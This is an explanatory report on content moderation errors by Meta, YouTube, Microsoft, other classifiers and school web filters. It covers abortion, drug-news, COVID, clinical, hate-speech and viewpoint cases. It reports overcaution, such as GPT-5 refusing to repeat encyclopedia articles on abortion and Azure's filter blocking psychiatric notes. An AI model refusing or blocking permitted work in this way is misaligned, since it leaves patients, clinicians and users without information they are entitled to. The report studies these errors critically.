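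The option to appeal offers little reassurance. A reproductive health centre at Emory University lost its Instagram account after posting an explanation of mifepristone, and its appeal failed. Meta restored the account only after the centre reached someone at the company. A Minnesota clinic won its appeal, but Meta suspended it again shortly afterwards, and the clinic also needed a personal contact to resolve the suspension.

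Rules on other subjects also catch abortion posts. Pinsof and York describe a woman whose posts Meta removed under its rule on dangerous organisations, although they only promoted Plan C and showed women discussing their experiences with abortion pills. According to Gizmodo, the Oversight Board worried in 2023 that Meta's rule against violent threats was catching debates about abortion, and told the company to distinguish threats from rhetoric. GPT-5 cited dosages and procedural details as reasons when it refused to repeat encyclopedia articles about abortion.

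### News about drug prices, and a patient's own story

Meta has also removed political news under the drug-sale rule. The Oversight Board's *Medicine-Related News in Malaysia* (2026) describes six stories about drug prices, trade and insurance that a Chinese-language newspaper posted on Facebook, each illustrated with pills or a branded medicine. One covered a Biden administration proposal to include a prescription drug in medical insurance, and another President Trump's revival of a policy to lower drug prices. Meta removed all six and took down the newspaper's page. It admitted the errors after the Board selected the cases.

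The Board had earlier asked Meta to check how often its reviewers misapply this rule. Meta responded with figures on how many removals it reverses after appeals. Those figures leave out users who don't appeal and users who appeal and wrongly lose, as the centre at Emory did.

A broader part of Meta's drug policy forbids users to admit to personal use of "high-risk drugs", including fentanyl, a powerful opioid that doctors also give as a painkiller. In February 2026 a woman posted an Instagram video about the side effects of medicines she had taken for nausea in pregnancy, and mentioned receiving fentanyl during labour. The Oversight Board's *Prescription drugs in pregnancy and childbirth* (2026) describes how an automated system detected the video, human reviewers agreed to remove it, and another review upheld the removal.

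Meta later called this an error, because its policy lets adults see posts about prescription use. Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026) says the company hides such posts from anyone under 18 and doesn't recommend them to other users. A pregnant 17-year-old therefore can't see the video even when Meta applies its policy correctly.

Meta does have a problem with drug marketing. The Oversight Board's *Promoting ketamine for non FDA approved treatments* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 2,100 questionable ads for prescription drugs on Facebook and Instagram in four weeks of 2022. Some described benefits without risks, and others promoted unapproved uses. An association of pharmacy regulators told the Board that it took less than a minute to find several posts featuring ketamine for recreational use. EFF concedes that content about drugs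 such as fentanyl, which are legal on prescription but widely abused, is difficult to moderate.

None of this justifies removing the Malaysian newspaper's stories. Meta missed drug marketing while it removed news about drug prices, so it seems to have trouble telling the two apart. Flagging more posts about medicine would catch more sellers, but also more newspapers and patients.

### Rules that follow expert opinion

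A rule against false health claims requires a company to decide which claims are false. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Meta left that decision to public health authorities. Its policy was to remove a claim if there was a public health emergency, the authorities considered the claim false, and the claim was likely to contribute directly to "imminent physical harm".

Some claims fitted this test easily. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) gives the example of posts saying that drinking bleach cures the virus. But on February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook extended its removal policy to posts saying that vaccines cause autism, that catching the disease is safer than vaccination, or that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured".

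It is hard to see how the last claim met the physical harm condition. Someone who thinks scientists made the virus may still wear a mask and get vaccinated. Facebook may have feared that the belief would weaken trust in health advice, but that is a much less direct danger than drinking bleach.

Facebook dropped the ban three and a half months later, on May 26, 2021, citing "ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin. The decision came as President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the question (Fortune, 2021). Facebook said it would stop removing the claim, but didn't say that the claim was true.

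The ban as worded didn't cover the separate theory that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory by accident. But people often discussed both theories together, and a filter or a hurried moderator could easily have confused them.

### Why the rule could forbid a legitimate dispute

When a rule depends on expert opinion, its effect can change overnight even if its basic test stays the same. A filter that flagged a post calling the virus man-made was correct on May 25, but flagging the same post two days later would have been an error. A more accurate filter would not have helped users who posted before the change.

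Experts also change their minds partly because other people present evidence against their views. A ban on contradicting the authorities hides some of that evidence from the public and can make agreement look stronger than it is. Scientists could still publish in journals, but members of the public who wanted to argue about the origin of COVID-19 on Facebook had fewer options.

Official advice on masks changed quickly. Early in the pandemic, Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease expert, advised Americans against wearing them. Nieman Lab used this example in February 2021 to question what Facebook would count as misinformation. Meta's policy later covered false claims that discouraged people from wearing masks, so a user who repeated the old official advice risked having the post removed.

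This kind of rule treats opposing positions differently by design. Users could say that the virus was natural but not that it was man-made. Google's health attribute, by contrast, covers a post about vaccination whatever position it takes. Few people would object to Facebook removing advice to drink bleach and leaving up warnings against it. Rules like Facebook's cause difficulty when a question is still open, or turns out to be open after a company has treated it as settled.

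Personal accounts are also hard to filter. According to PolitiFact, some of the most popular anti-vaccine posts in 2021 were first-person stories of supposed side effects, including a video of a nurse who fainted after her injection, though any kind of pain made her faint. But vaccines do occasionally cause serious reactions, and a patient who truthfully describes one may sound just like someone who made up a story. A filter can't check whether either account is true.

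### What the removals achieved

The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) reviewed Meta's whole policy on the subject. At the time, Meta was removing content that made any of about 80 separate claims. It had taken down 27 million pieces of content between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million, about 5%, after appeals. The share removed by mistake could be higher or lower, since many users don't appeal and appeals can be decided wrongly.

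The Board criticised Meta for never asking the health authorities to reassess the claims. It also warned that some governments had used the pandemic as an excuse to silence critics or control discussion of the virus's origins. Yet it advised Meta to keep the policy while the WHO considered COVID-19 an international emergency, and to review each claim and explain how it could lead to physical harm.

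The Board's main reason was the risk to vulnerable people. In its 2022 request, Meta said that 80% of people in rich countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with 13% in poor ones. Many people who might believe a false claim still had no protection from the disease. Meta insisted on a single worldwide rule, so the Board couldn't recommend relaxing it only where most people were vaccinated.

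This is a good argument for taking false health claims seriously, but it is weaker evidence that deleting posts saved lives. The Board complained that researchers lacked the data to judge whether Meta's response worked. Facebook also had milder options, such as warning labels. It reported in 2020 that 95% of the time, people who saw a label did not go on to view the post. It gave no comparable figure for posts without labels, so the labels' effect is uncertain too.

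Meta ended the COVID-19 rules in June 2023 in the United States and other countries that no longer had a national emergency, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*.

### YouTube invites banned creators back

YouTube had similar rules. It had removed about 200,000 videos by October 2020, when it extended its policy to claims about vaccines. Deseret News (2025) reports that YouTube gradually loosened its restrictions and retired its standalone COVID-19 policies by December 2024.

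On September 23, 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, wrote to the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. They said creators could rejoin if YouTube had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules "that are no longer in effect", CBS News reported. YouTube planned to start with a small group, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations*. Because the offer applied to bans under expired rules, YouTube didn't have to decide which of the original bans had been mistakes.

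The letter also said that Biden administration officials had "pressed the company" over COVID-19 posts that didn't break its rules, as quoted by The Washington Stand, a conservative news site. But Alphabet maintained that it had written its rules independently, according to The A.V. Club's *COVID-19 misinformation is back on the menu because YouTube "values conservative voices"*.

Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had given evidence and none had described coercion. He added that the 200,000 removals and the first vaccine rules dated from Trump's first term. He accused the company of changing its story to please Trump. YouTube settled Trump's lawsuit over his suspended account for $24.5 million within days of the letter.

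Both accounts of the Biden years could be true, because officials can press a company without forcing it to act. Tying a platform's rules to official advice still has a weakness. Governments appoint many of the people who give that advice, so an administration of either party could influence what the platform treats as false without asking it to delete a post.

### Clinical language in Microsoft's tables

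Filters for suicide and sexual content process a lot of medical writing. Microsoft's self-harm category covers language about deliberately injuring or killing oneself, and its sexual category covers language about genitals, romantic relationships and sexual acts. Its severity tables for both categories rate medical and educational uses as safe, but other entries in the tables cover much of what patients and doctors write.

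Microsoft puts "personal experiences related to self-harm, including seeking professional help" at the low level in its self-harm table, and "medical prescriptions and diagnosis" at the same level in its sexual table. The default threshold for both categories is medium, so the filter should pass these texts unless a customer has chosen the strictest setting.

Six invented texts show how the wording would apply:

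| Text | Entries that fit | Level | Result at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have been hurting myself. How do I find a therapist?" | Personal experiences, including seeking professional help | Low | Passes |
| "My doctor prescribed tablets for erectile dysfunction." | Medical prescriptions and diagnosis | Low | Passes |
| "Patient reports past suicidal thoughts." | Medical use; personal experiences about suicide | Safe or medium | Unclear |
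| "Doctors should never help a patient to die." | Opinionated views on self-harm | Low | Passes |
| "Dying patients should have the right to end their lives with a doctor's help." | Opinionated views on self-harm; endorsement of suicide | Low or high | Unclear |
| "This abortion bill has no exception for rape or incest." | References to incest | High | Blocked |

The last text uses a standard phrase from American abortion politics. Supporters of such exceptions use it, as do opponents explaining why they reject them. But Microsoft's high level covers "explicit or potential references to incest" and makes no allowance for legal or political discussion. Even the most lenient threshold blocks content rated high, so it would block this text. The same level covers any "potential reference to underage sex", which could include a parents' complaint about a novel in a school library or a campaign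 for sex education.

Microsoft's classifier could treat the two statements on assisted dying differently. Microsoft rates opinions about ending one's life as low severity and endorsements of suicide as high. The opponent's statement fits only the first description, but the supporter's could fit both. Microsoft surely wrote the high-severity entry with its sample text in mind, which urges the reader to commit suicide and calls it noble. Testing is needed to establish whether the classifier distinguishes such text from support for assisted dying.

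### Blocked psychiatric notes

One developer's experience suggests that the filter misreads clinical notes. Müller (2025) was building software that writes up sessions for psychologists and psychiatrists. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's forum, he complained that the system reliably blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions" and "suicidal thoughts considered / denied". He wrote that clinicians have to record these assessments and that he would have to change suppliers if the blocking continued. He had already asked for an exemption and seen no result.

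"No self-injury intentions" means that the patient does not intend to hurt himself. In a medical record, the phrase belongs at Microsoft's safe level, so blocking it is a classification error. A Microsoft moderator agreed that such statements are medically necessary and harmless, and explained that the filter is "intentionally conservative" and can't distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. Müller didn't say which self-harm threshold he was using, and his single complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

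The moderator suggested that a clinician review each note and send the language model only redacted or approved sections. Approval wouldn't help much, because the text would still contain the same words. Redaction might get the note past the filter, but a psychiatric summary that omits the suicide assessment could mislead the next doctor. She also suggested labelling each note as clinical, which was more practical, though she warned that it might not work. She added that Microsoft can grant limited exceptions to clinics with suitable safeguards.

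Social networks make similar mistakes. Meta removed two posts that raised awareness of eating disorders under its rule on suicide and self-injury. In *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), the Oversight Board advised Meta to prepare better for awareness weeks. In 2026 Meta also removed an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva. It restored the video behind a warning screen after the Board took up the case, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

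The case for caution is stronger for suicide than for most subjects. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote its letters to AI companies after suicides linked to AI chats, and a filter that misses one request for instructions may contribute to a death. A company that runs a public chatbot can't know whether a user who mentions suicide is a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. Müller's users, by contrast, were licensed clinicians who had to log in.

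Blocking also doesn't necessarily protect the person in danger. When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the user sees a helpline number only if the developer has added one. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who wants to hurt himself after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting lets the chatbot answer this message, but the strictest setting, which a school might choose to protect its pupils, would block it.

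## Hate-speech filters and debate about race, religion and gender

Hate-speech filters can misclassify complaints about discrimination, much as Microsoft's filter misclassified psychiatric notes. A woman who complains that a shop turned her away for being Muslim has to name her religion and repeat the insult, and posts that attack Muslims contain the same words.

### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

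Hateful posts about gay people usually contain the word "gay". A classifier will treat the word as evidence of hate unless its training data also includes plenty of harmless posts that use it. People who collect this data are looking for hate, so they often gather too few harmless posts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that in HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for minority groups were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on those sentences could label every one of them hateful and be right 85% of the time. If it applied the same rule elsewhere, it would also flag the sentence "I'm gay", a mistake that *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* describes as common.

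Counter-speech, which answers or criticises hate speech, is especially vulnerable to filters because it often quotes that speech. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) studied tweets from 2022 about women in the British Parliament. Some followed a newspaper's allegation that the Labour politician Angela Rayner had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. Anyone calling the story sexist had to refer to it.

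Human annotators labelled 1,343 tweets as sexist, anti-sexist or neither, and five open language models then did the same. The models often classed anti-sexist tweets as harmful, especially around heated political events. All five were small, so the best current models may do better. Three people labelled 510 of the tweets, and when they disagreed, the study oddly used the minority's label. However, none of those tweets received both the sexist and the anti-sexist label, so when a model labelled one of the anti-sexist tweets sexist, its label differed from all three annotators' labels.

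### Microsoft's hate table

Microsoft defines its hate category as content that "attacks or uses discriminatory language" about people because of traits such as race, religion, disability or gender identity. But the low level of its severity table includes "positive characterization or protection of the Identity groups", alongside stereotypes and prejudiced views. By that wording, a statement that Sikhs deserve protection from attack would count as low-severity harm.

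Microsoft may have been thinking of flattering stereotypes, such as the claim that all Asians are good at maths. That would explain "positive characterization" but not "protection". Microsoft's sample text for the safe level makes the wording even harder to follow, because it clearly protects a group by arguing that the police shouldn't kill Black people for the colour of their skin.

By default, the filter blocks hate content only if it is rated medium or higher, so statements of this kind normally pass. A school that chooses the strictest setting to keep out bigotry could also block statements against bigotry, as well as slurs quoted in dictionaries and research papers, because Microsoft rates both as low severity.

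The low level for images lists "Protection" next to Nazi symbolism and gives the "No Hate Speech" movement as an example. Since Microsoft sets the default threshold at low for some image models, the filter could block that campaign's posters without anyone choosing a strict setting. The medium level for images includes "Nazi flag, confederate flag, and LGBTQIA+ variations and merchandise". The last phrase probably means rainbow versions of those flags, but a hurried annotator could take it to include Pride merchandise.

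### Denying that a group exists

Microsoft's medium level for text covers "denying or demeaning identity groups existence". In some disputes, this rule affects both sides, since it covers the claim that the Palestinians are an invented people and the same claim about the Jews. In disputes over gender identity, it mostly affects one side.

Suppose a parliament is debating a bill to add a third gender to passports. An opponent writes, "Nobody is non-binary. There are two sexes, and passports should record them." A supporter writes, "Non-binary people exist, and their passports should say so." Under Microsoft's wording, the first statement is rated medium because it denies that a group exists, so the filter blocks it. The second supports the group, so it is rated low at most and passes. If the classifier follows the wording, the filter discriminates by viewpoint, even if Microsoft never had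 such a debate in mind.

People who agree with the opponent complain that the rule settles the argument in advance. They think the law should be based on sex rather than gender identity, and they can't explain why without disputing what the supporter assumes. They also point out that the statement is about a law and threatens nobody.

Supporters of the rule answer that the statement is also about particular people. In their view, non-binary teenagers who read it are being told that they are mistaken or lying about themselves, and hostile users can repeat it until those teenagers leave the site. Supporters see no reason the teenagers should put up with this when few websites would host a daily argument about whether Jews are a real people.

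Much depends on what "existence" means. "Trans women are male" denies what many trans women say they are, but not that they exist. One annotator might pass it as an opinion about sex, while another might flag it as demeaning. Microsoft could reduce the conflict by separating personal abuse from claims in policy debates. Meta loosened its rules on such statements in 2025.

### Five commercial services

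Hartmann and colleagues tested filters by sending five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. They ran the tests between March and August 2024 on four collections of texts already labelled as hateful or harmless. They tested an older Microsoft product, Azure Content Moderator, so the Microsoft results don't show how the severity table works in practice.

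The ToxiGen collection contains many machine-written sentences that belittle a group without using slurs, while the hate in HateXplain is mostly open abuse.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
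| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

OpenAI's 33% is doubtful, because the accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report for the same test implies that it missed about 54%.

Perspective missed three-quarters of the veiled hate in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. A website that lowered its threshold to catch more veiled hate would block even more harmless posts, and raising it would let more veiled hate through, because changing the threshold doesn't help the filter tell the two apart.

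AUC measures how well a filter separates hateful text from harmless text. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Perspective reached 83% on ToxiGen, so a lower threshold would have helped considerably if all hate looked like ToxiGen's. Google scored 52% on HateXplain, so close to guessing that no threshold could have separated the hateful posts from the harmless ones.

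To find the cause, the researchers then took sentences that named a minority group, replaced the name with that of the corresponding majority group, and compared the scores. Most names of minority groups raised the score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Names for Latino people mostly lowered it. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the services treat some groups' names as signs of hate. Other words, including "lucky" and "health", made services miss hateful sentences.

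Two of the researchers read 928 texts that had been counted as wrongly flagged. Neutral sentences that only named a group made up 15% to 27% of these texts for four of the services and 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% for each of the five. The two researchers thought some of the flags were correct, including 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's, so the services' true error rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

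Google's worst result was on ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, where it flagged 385 of 400 although half were harmless. This may have a different cause, because the researchers chose the categories of each service that best matched each dataset and used the highest score. If they included Google's religion attribute, which labels a text's subject, many of the flags were correct under Google's definition, and the mistake was to treat that label as a sign of hate. The classifier itself was badly wrong if they used only categories such as "toxic" and "derogatory".

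### A stricter setting on Twitch

On Twitch, a live-streaming site, each streamer can set the strictness of an automatic chat filter called AutoMod. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested the filter in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* by posting more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets in channels nobody else could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful comments and about 16% of the harmless ones.

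AutoMod relies heavily on slurs to detect hate speech. The researchers took 110 hateful comments that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for those groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

Twitch's guidelines say that people may use such words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when their intent is clear, so AutoMod makes a classification error when it blocks these uses. To measure how often this happens, Shukla and colleagues had a language model write educational or supportive sentences using 20 sensitive words and phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. The rate in ordinary chat must be far lower, since every test sentence contained a phrase chosen as likely to trigger the filter. The strictest setting blocked most of the harmless sentences that the middle one allowed,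 yet raising the level improved AutoMod's performance in the main tests by only 1.1%.

AutoMod also evaluates each message separately. It blocked 35 of the 100 hateful messages the researchers sent, and blocked the same 35 when they sent them again mixed with 100 harmless ones. A filter that works this way can't detect that a user is quoting an insult from the previous message to object to it.

### Flags on political comments

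*Identity-related Speech Suppression* measures how much more often services wrongly flag texts about a particular group. The researchers used about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly plot summaries. They tested OpenAI's moderation service, Google's, Perspective, Llama Guard and a moderation prompt written by Anthropic for its model Claude. For each of nine groups, they calculated

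suppression = share of harmless texts about the group that the service flags / share of all harmless texts that it flags

A value of 1 means that the group fares the same as everyone else. OpenAI's worst result on the short texts was 2.19, for non-Christian religions. Since OpenAI wrongly flagged about 20% of all the harmless short texts, it must have flagged about 44% of those about non-Christian religions. Its worst result on the longer texts was higher, at 5.05 for texts about men. But it wrongly flagged only 3% of all the harmless longer texts, so the rate for those about men was about 15%.

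Majority groups were affected too. White people had the worst ratio on the short texts for both Llama Guard (2.33) and Anthropic's prompt (1.97), and Llama Guard's ratio was also high for non-white people. These filters may be reacting to race as a subject, regardless of which racial group a comment is about.

For each service, the researchers also read 50 short texts it had wrongly flagged or scored too high. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's texts, 35 of Anthropic's, 26 of Llama Guard's, 25 of Google's and 6 of Perspective's. Most of these figures are high, but the study doesn't report how common politics was among the harmless comments in general. Some of the flags are also debatable, since 23 of OpenAI's 50 texts contained biased remarks about a group, although the people who labelled the collections had considered those texts harmless.

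In one collection, earlier researchers had inserted different group names into short phrases, so any difference between groups must come from the names. OpenAI had trained its filter on similar artificial examples, and the filter's ratio was 0 or close to it for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. For non-Christian religions it was 0.1, compared with 2.19 across all the short texts. The names alone can't explain that higher figure, so the filter is probably reacting to what people discuss alongside them, such as war or terrorism. Adding artificial examples seems to correct the effect of a name fairly well, but it doesn't train a filter to recognise an argument about religion as harmless.

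### Seven systems that disagree

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested whether different systems agree about hate speech. They wrote 55 insulting phrases and combined each with 125 groups, the words "all" or "some", and 70 optional endings that incited hostility or harm. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, with the same insults for every group. The moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four chat models and Perspective each scored the sentences from 0 to 1.

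The average score for sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) to 0.97 (Mistral's service). For sentences about "woke people", it ranged from 0.42 (OpenAI's service) to 0.94 (Mistral's). These gaps don't necessarily mean different decisions, because each system has its own kind of score and threshold. OpenAI's service seems to flag a text at 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.63. But the yes-or-no decisions also differed, and some chat models' thresholds for flagging an insult varied with the group insulted.

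Disagreement was greatest for groups defined by interests, education or class:

| Type of group | Average score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Race | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Religion | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Class | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Interest group, such as animal rights activists | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Hate-speech rules usually protect traits such as race and religion, so a system that gives a lower score to an insult against animal rights activists may be applying the usual definition correctly rather than showing bias. Fasching and Lelkes gave the chat models no definition because they wanted to see what the models themselves treated as hate. The results therefore reflect what each model learned in training. *xList-Hate* (2026) similarly concludes that language models have no single, stable notion of hate speech, and attributes their biases to training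 data and the goals developers train them towards.

The researchers also tested sentences that praised the groups. Most systems scored these very low, but Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Mistral's filter could be reacting to the name alone, but its score would be right under a rule like Microsoft's, which rates glorification of the Klan as high severity.

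*AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, quotes Lelkes as saying that companies decide what people may say online "without any consistent standard". Moderation would be easier to predict if all companies shared one definition, but if that definition were too broad, people whose posts it blocked could not turn to another platform.

### The end of Perspective

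Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another service, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. At its peak the free service handled 500 million requests a day, and it became the standard tool for measuring abuse online. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or examined it.

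Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts, which will let researchers check old results and compare new filters with a fixed record. But a word-swapping test needs scores for new sentences, which an archive can't supply.

Perspective was a flawed measuring tool even while it was running. Jigsaw retrained it without clearly marking the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. A study comparing online abuse in two different years could have mistaken such an update for a drop in abuse.

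The labels used to train Perspective didn't match Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could apply the label if either part was true. A rude remark about a politician that is unlikely to drive anyone away is not toxic under the definition but is toxic under the labelling instructions, so the classifier learned a broader rule than the one Jigsaw had published. On tweets by members of Congress, Perspective's scores matched human judgments of incivility poorly, with an F1 of 0.33 at the best possible threshold.

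Researchers know about these faults largely because Jigsaw published more about Perspective than its competitors do about their filters. It reported early on that the service rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and it ran a public competition to fix the problem. The work seems to have helped, since Perspective's worst ratio in *Identity-related Speech Suppression* was 1.58, lower than the worst ratio of any of the other four services. Even so, Hartmann and colleagues call its remaining biases "measurable but not explicable", because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. After the closure, researchers will no longer be able to measure those biases on new texts.

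OpenAI's moderation service is also free, and many researchers may use it. But the model name in their requests refers to the latest version, so OpenAI can change the model they get, and results from different years may again not be comparable.

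## School web filters and a court's ruling on viewpoint

American public schools filter the web too, and because they are government bodies, the First Amendment limits what they may block. Their filters are usually simpler than the services that score text. A vendor sorts websites into categories such as games, weapons or religion, and the school decides which categories to block. When a student opens a page, the filter looks up the site in the vendor's list, so a single label can block everything on an organisation's site.

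### What schools have to block

The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in 2000, applies to schools and libraries that get federal discounts on internet access. The FCC, which makes the rules for these discounts, explains in its guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)* that recipients must block pictures that are obscene, child pornography or harmful to minors. The blocking requirement covers only pictures, so it doesn't require schools to block articles about guns, abortion or gay rights.

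Schools must also have a policy on "inappropriate matter", but local boards decide what that means. In an order published in the Federal Register (2011), the FCC disagreed with an audit that faulted a school for allowing Facebook and MySpace. The FCC can refuse the discount to a school that doesn't filter out pornography, but the Act sets no penalty for blocking too much, as The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) points out.

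### The Camdenton case

In 2011, a student and four organisations that support gay people sued the Camdenton school district in Missouri. The lead plaintiff was PFLAG (Parents, Families, and Friends of Lesbians and Gays). Judge Nanette Laughrey of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri set out the facts in the court's *Order* (2012).

Camdenton used a free list called URL Blacklist, created by someone in Britain who used the name "Dr. Guardian". The district blocked four of its categories: advertisements, pornography, "mixed adult" and "sexuality". URL Blacklist had filled "sexuality" from DMOZ, a directory of websites compiled by volunteers. DMOZ listed sites about sexuality separately from sites for gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and divided the latter into subjects such as history, law and politics. URL Blacklist put over 99% of both groups into "sexuality", so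 a site on the history of gay rights got the same label as a site about sex.

PFLAG found 41 sites supportive of gay people that URL Blacklist's "sexuality" category blocked. PFLAG tested the sites on five other filters made for schools, and none were blocked. URL Blacklist generally put sites with a negative view of gay people under "religion", which Camdenton left open, but it put Evangelicals Concerned, a religious site that supports gay people, under "sexuality". A student using a school computer could therefore read religious arguments against homosexuality but could not open Evangelicals Concerned.

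The district produced a small list of supportive sites that its filter allowed. Laughrey gave the list little weight, partly because the filter also let through many sexually explicit sites, so it could have allowed the supportive ones by accident. In a test on 500 explicit sites, URL Blacklist missed over 30%, while a rival product, CIPAFilter, missed 3.2%. CIPAFilter's developer ran the test, which may have left out URL Blacklist's separate pornography category. That category could have caught some of the sites URL Blacklist missed. The comparison of the 41 supportive sites is better evidence of unequal treatment, although PFLAG chose the sites.

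### Unblocking on request

The Camdenton school district argued that any student could ask it to unblock a site. It answered requests within 24 hours, and over five or six years it had granted around 80% of about 2,000 requests. By the district's own judgment, then, the filter had wrongly blocked most of the sites students asked for.

Laughrey rejected this defence. The request form asked for a username based on the student's real name, and the student who had joined the lawsuit said she was afraid that a request would expose her to more taunting. Even with an anonymous form, students would have had to ask permission and wait up to a day to read one side of the debate, while they could read the other side immediately.

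The Supreme Court upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act in 2003, and the leading opinion accepted unblocking on request as a remedy for filters that block too much. But nobody in that case argued that the filters favoured a viewpoint. Laughrey wrote that the request procedure in Camdenton burdened only one viewpoint.

### From a careless category to discrimination

The district hadn't written the "sexuality" category, and it denied that its filter discriminated. Laughrey inferred intent largely from what the district did after the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, explained the problem in two letters. The district unblocked the four sites named in the letters, but the superintendent testified that he took no other steps to find supportive sites. He also agreed that a school board member had expressed concern about students visiting websites "saying it's okay to be gay".

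Under the rules Laughrey applied, a school may keep a whole subject off its library computers if the choice is reasonable. If it allows the subject but excludes one viewpoint, it needs a compelling reason and a narrowly designed rule. She accepted that protecting children from pornography was a compelling reason. But other filters could do this without blocking supportive sites, so Camdenton's system wasn't narrow enough.

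Tom Mickes, the district's lawyer, had defended the filter as a local decision, telling The Washington Times (2011) that the district should follow what people in Missouri need, "not what somebody in New York wants". Federal rules leave much of this choice to local boards, but a local majority can't authorise a school to suppress one side of a dispute.

A wider ban might have been easier to defend. Laughrey wrote that if the district had excluded all material on gay issues, for and against, she would have applied the looser test, though she didn't say such a ban would pass. A district that wanted to avoid a lawsuit might block both sides, which would end the viewpoint discrimination but reduce what students could read.

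### A settlement and a "script error"

On February 15, 2012, Laughrey issued a preliminary injunction giving the district 30 days to stop using the filter as configured. This temporary order was based on her finding that PFLAG was likely to win. The case never went to trial, and in April the *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2012) recorded a settlement. The district agreed to open the sites named in the lawsuit and watch the "sexuality" category for others. It also had to report every three months, for 18 months, what the category blocked, and pay $125,000 in legal costs. Education Week (2012) reported that Mickes still thought the district would eventually have won.

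The day before the injunction, the district told the court that URL Blacklist had found a "script error" behind the blocking. Correcting it unblocked some of the supportive sites but not all. The original fault may therefore have been a classification error rather than an overbroad definition, but it is hard to tell. A school librarian testified that URL Blacklist had no clear criteria for its categories, and without a written definition of "sexuality", nobody could say which sites were listed there by mistake.

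### A gun-control debate in Woodbury

In May 2014, Andrew Lampart, an 18-year-old at Nonnewaug High School in Woodbury, Connecticut, was researching a classroom debate on gun control. The school's filter blocked the National Rifle Association's website. He tried groups on the other side, found that he could open their sites, and went on to test other disputes. FOX61, a local television station, reported what he found:

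| Dispute | Blocked | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Gun laws | National Rifle Association | Moms Demand Action, Newtown Action Alliance |
| Abortion | "Right-to-life" groups | Planned Parenthood, Pro-Choice America |
| State parties | Connecticut Republicans | Connecticut Democrats |
| Religion | The Vatican, Christianity.com | Islam-guide.com |

*CT School District Apologizes For Blocking Conservative Websites* (Tuccille, 2014) reproduces Lampart's full list of 21 blocked sites and 14 open ones. Lampart chose the sites himself, and the pattern had exceptions. The filter also blocked Right Wing Watch, a liberal project that monitors conservatives, and the Connecticut Mirror, a news site. But the district acknowledged in a letter that the ratings seemed inconsistent "along conservative and liberal lines".

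The school blocked a category called "political/advocacy groups" for students, though not for teachers. It allowed sites marked "not rated", which the vendor, Dell, hadn't yet classified. The district said that many of the conservative sites were in the blocked category and many of the liberal ones were not rated. Dell said that it rates the busiest sites first and has no categories for conservative or liberal politics. It added that blocking for the advocacy category is off by default and that the school had turned it on.

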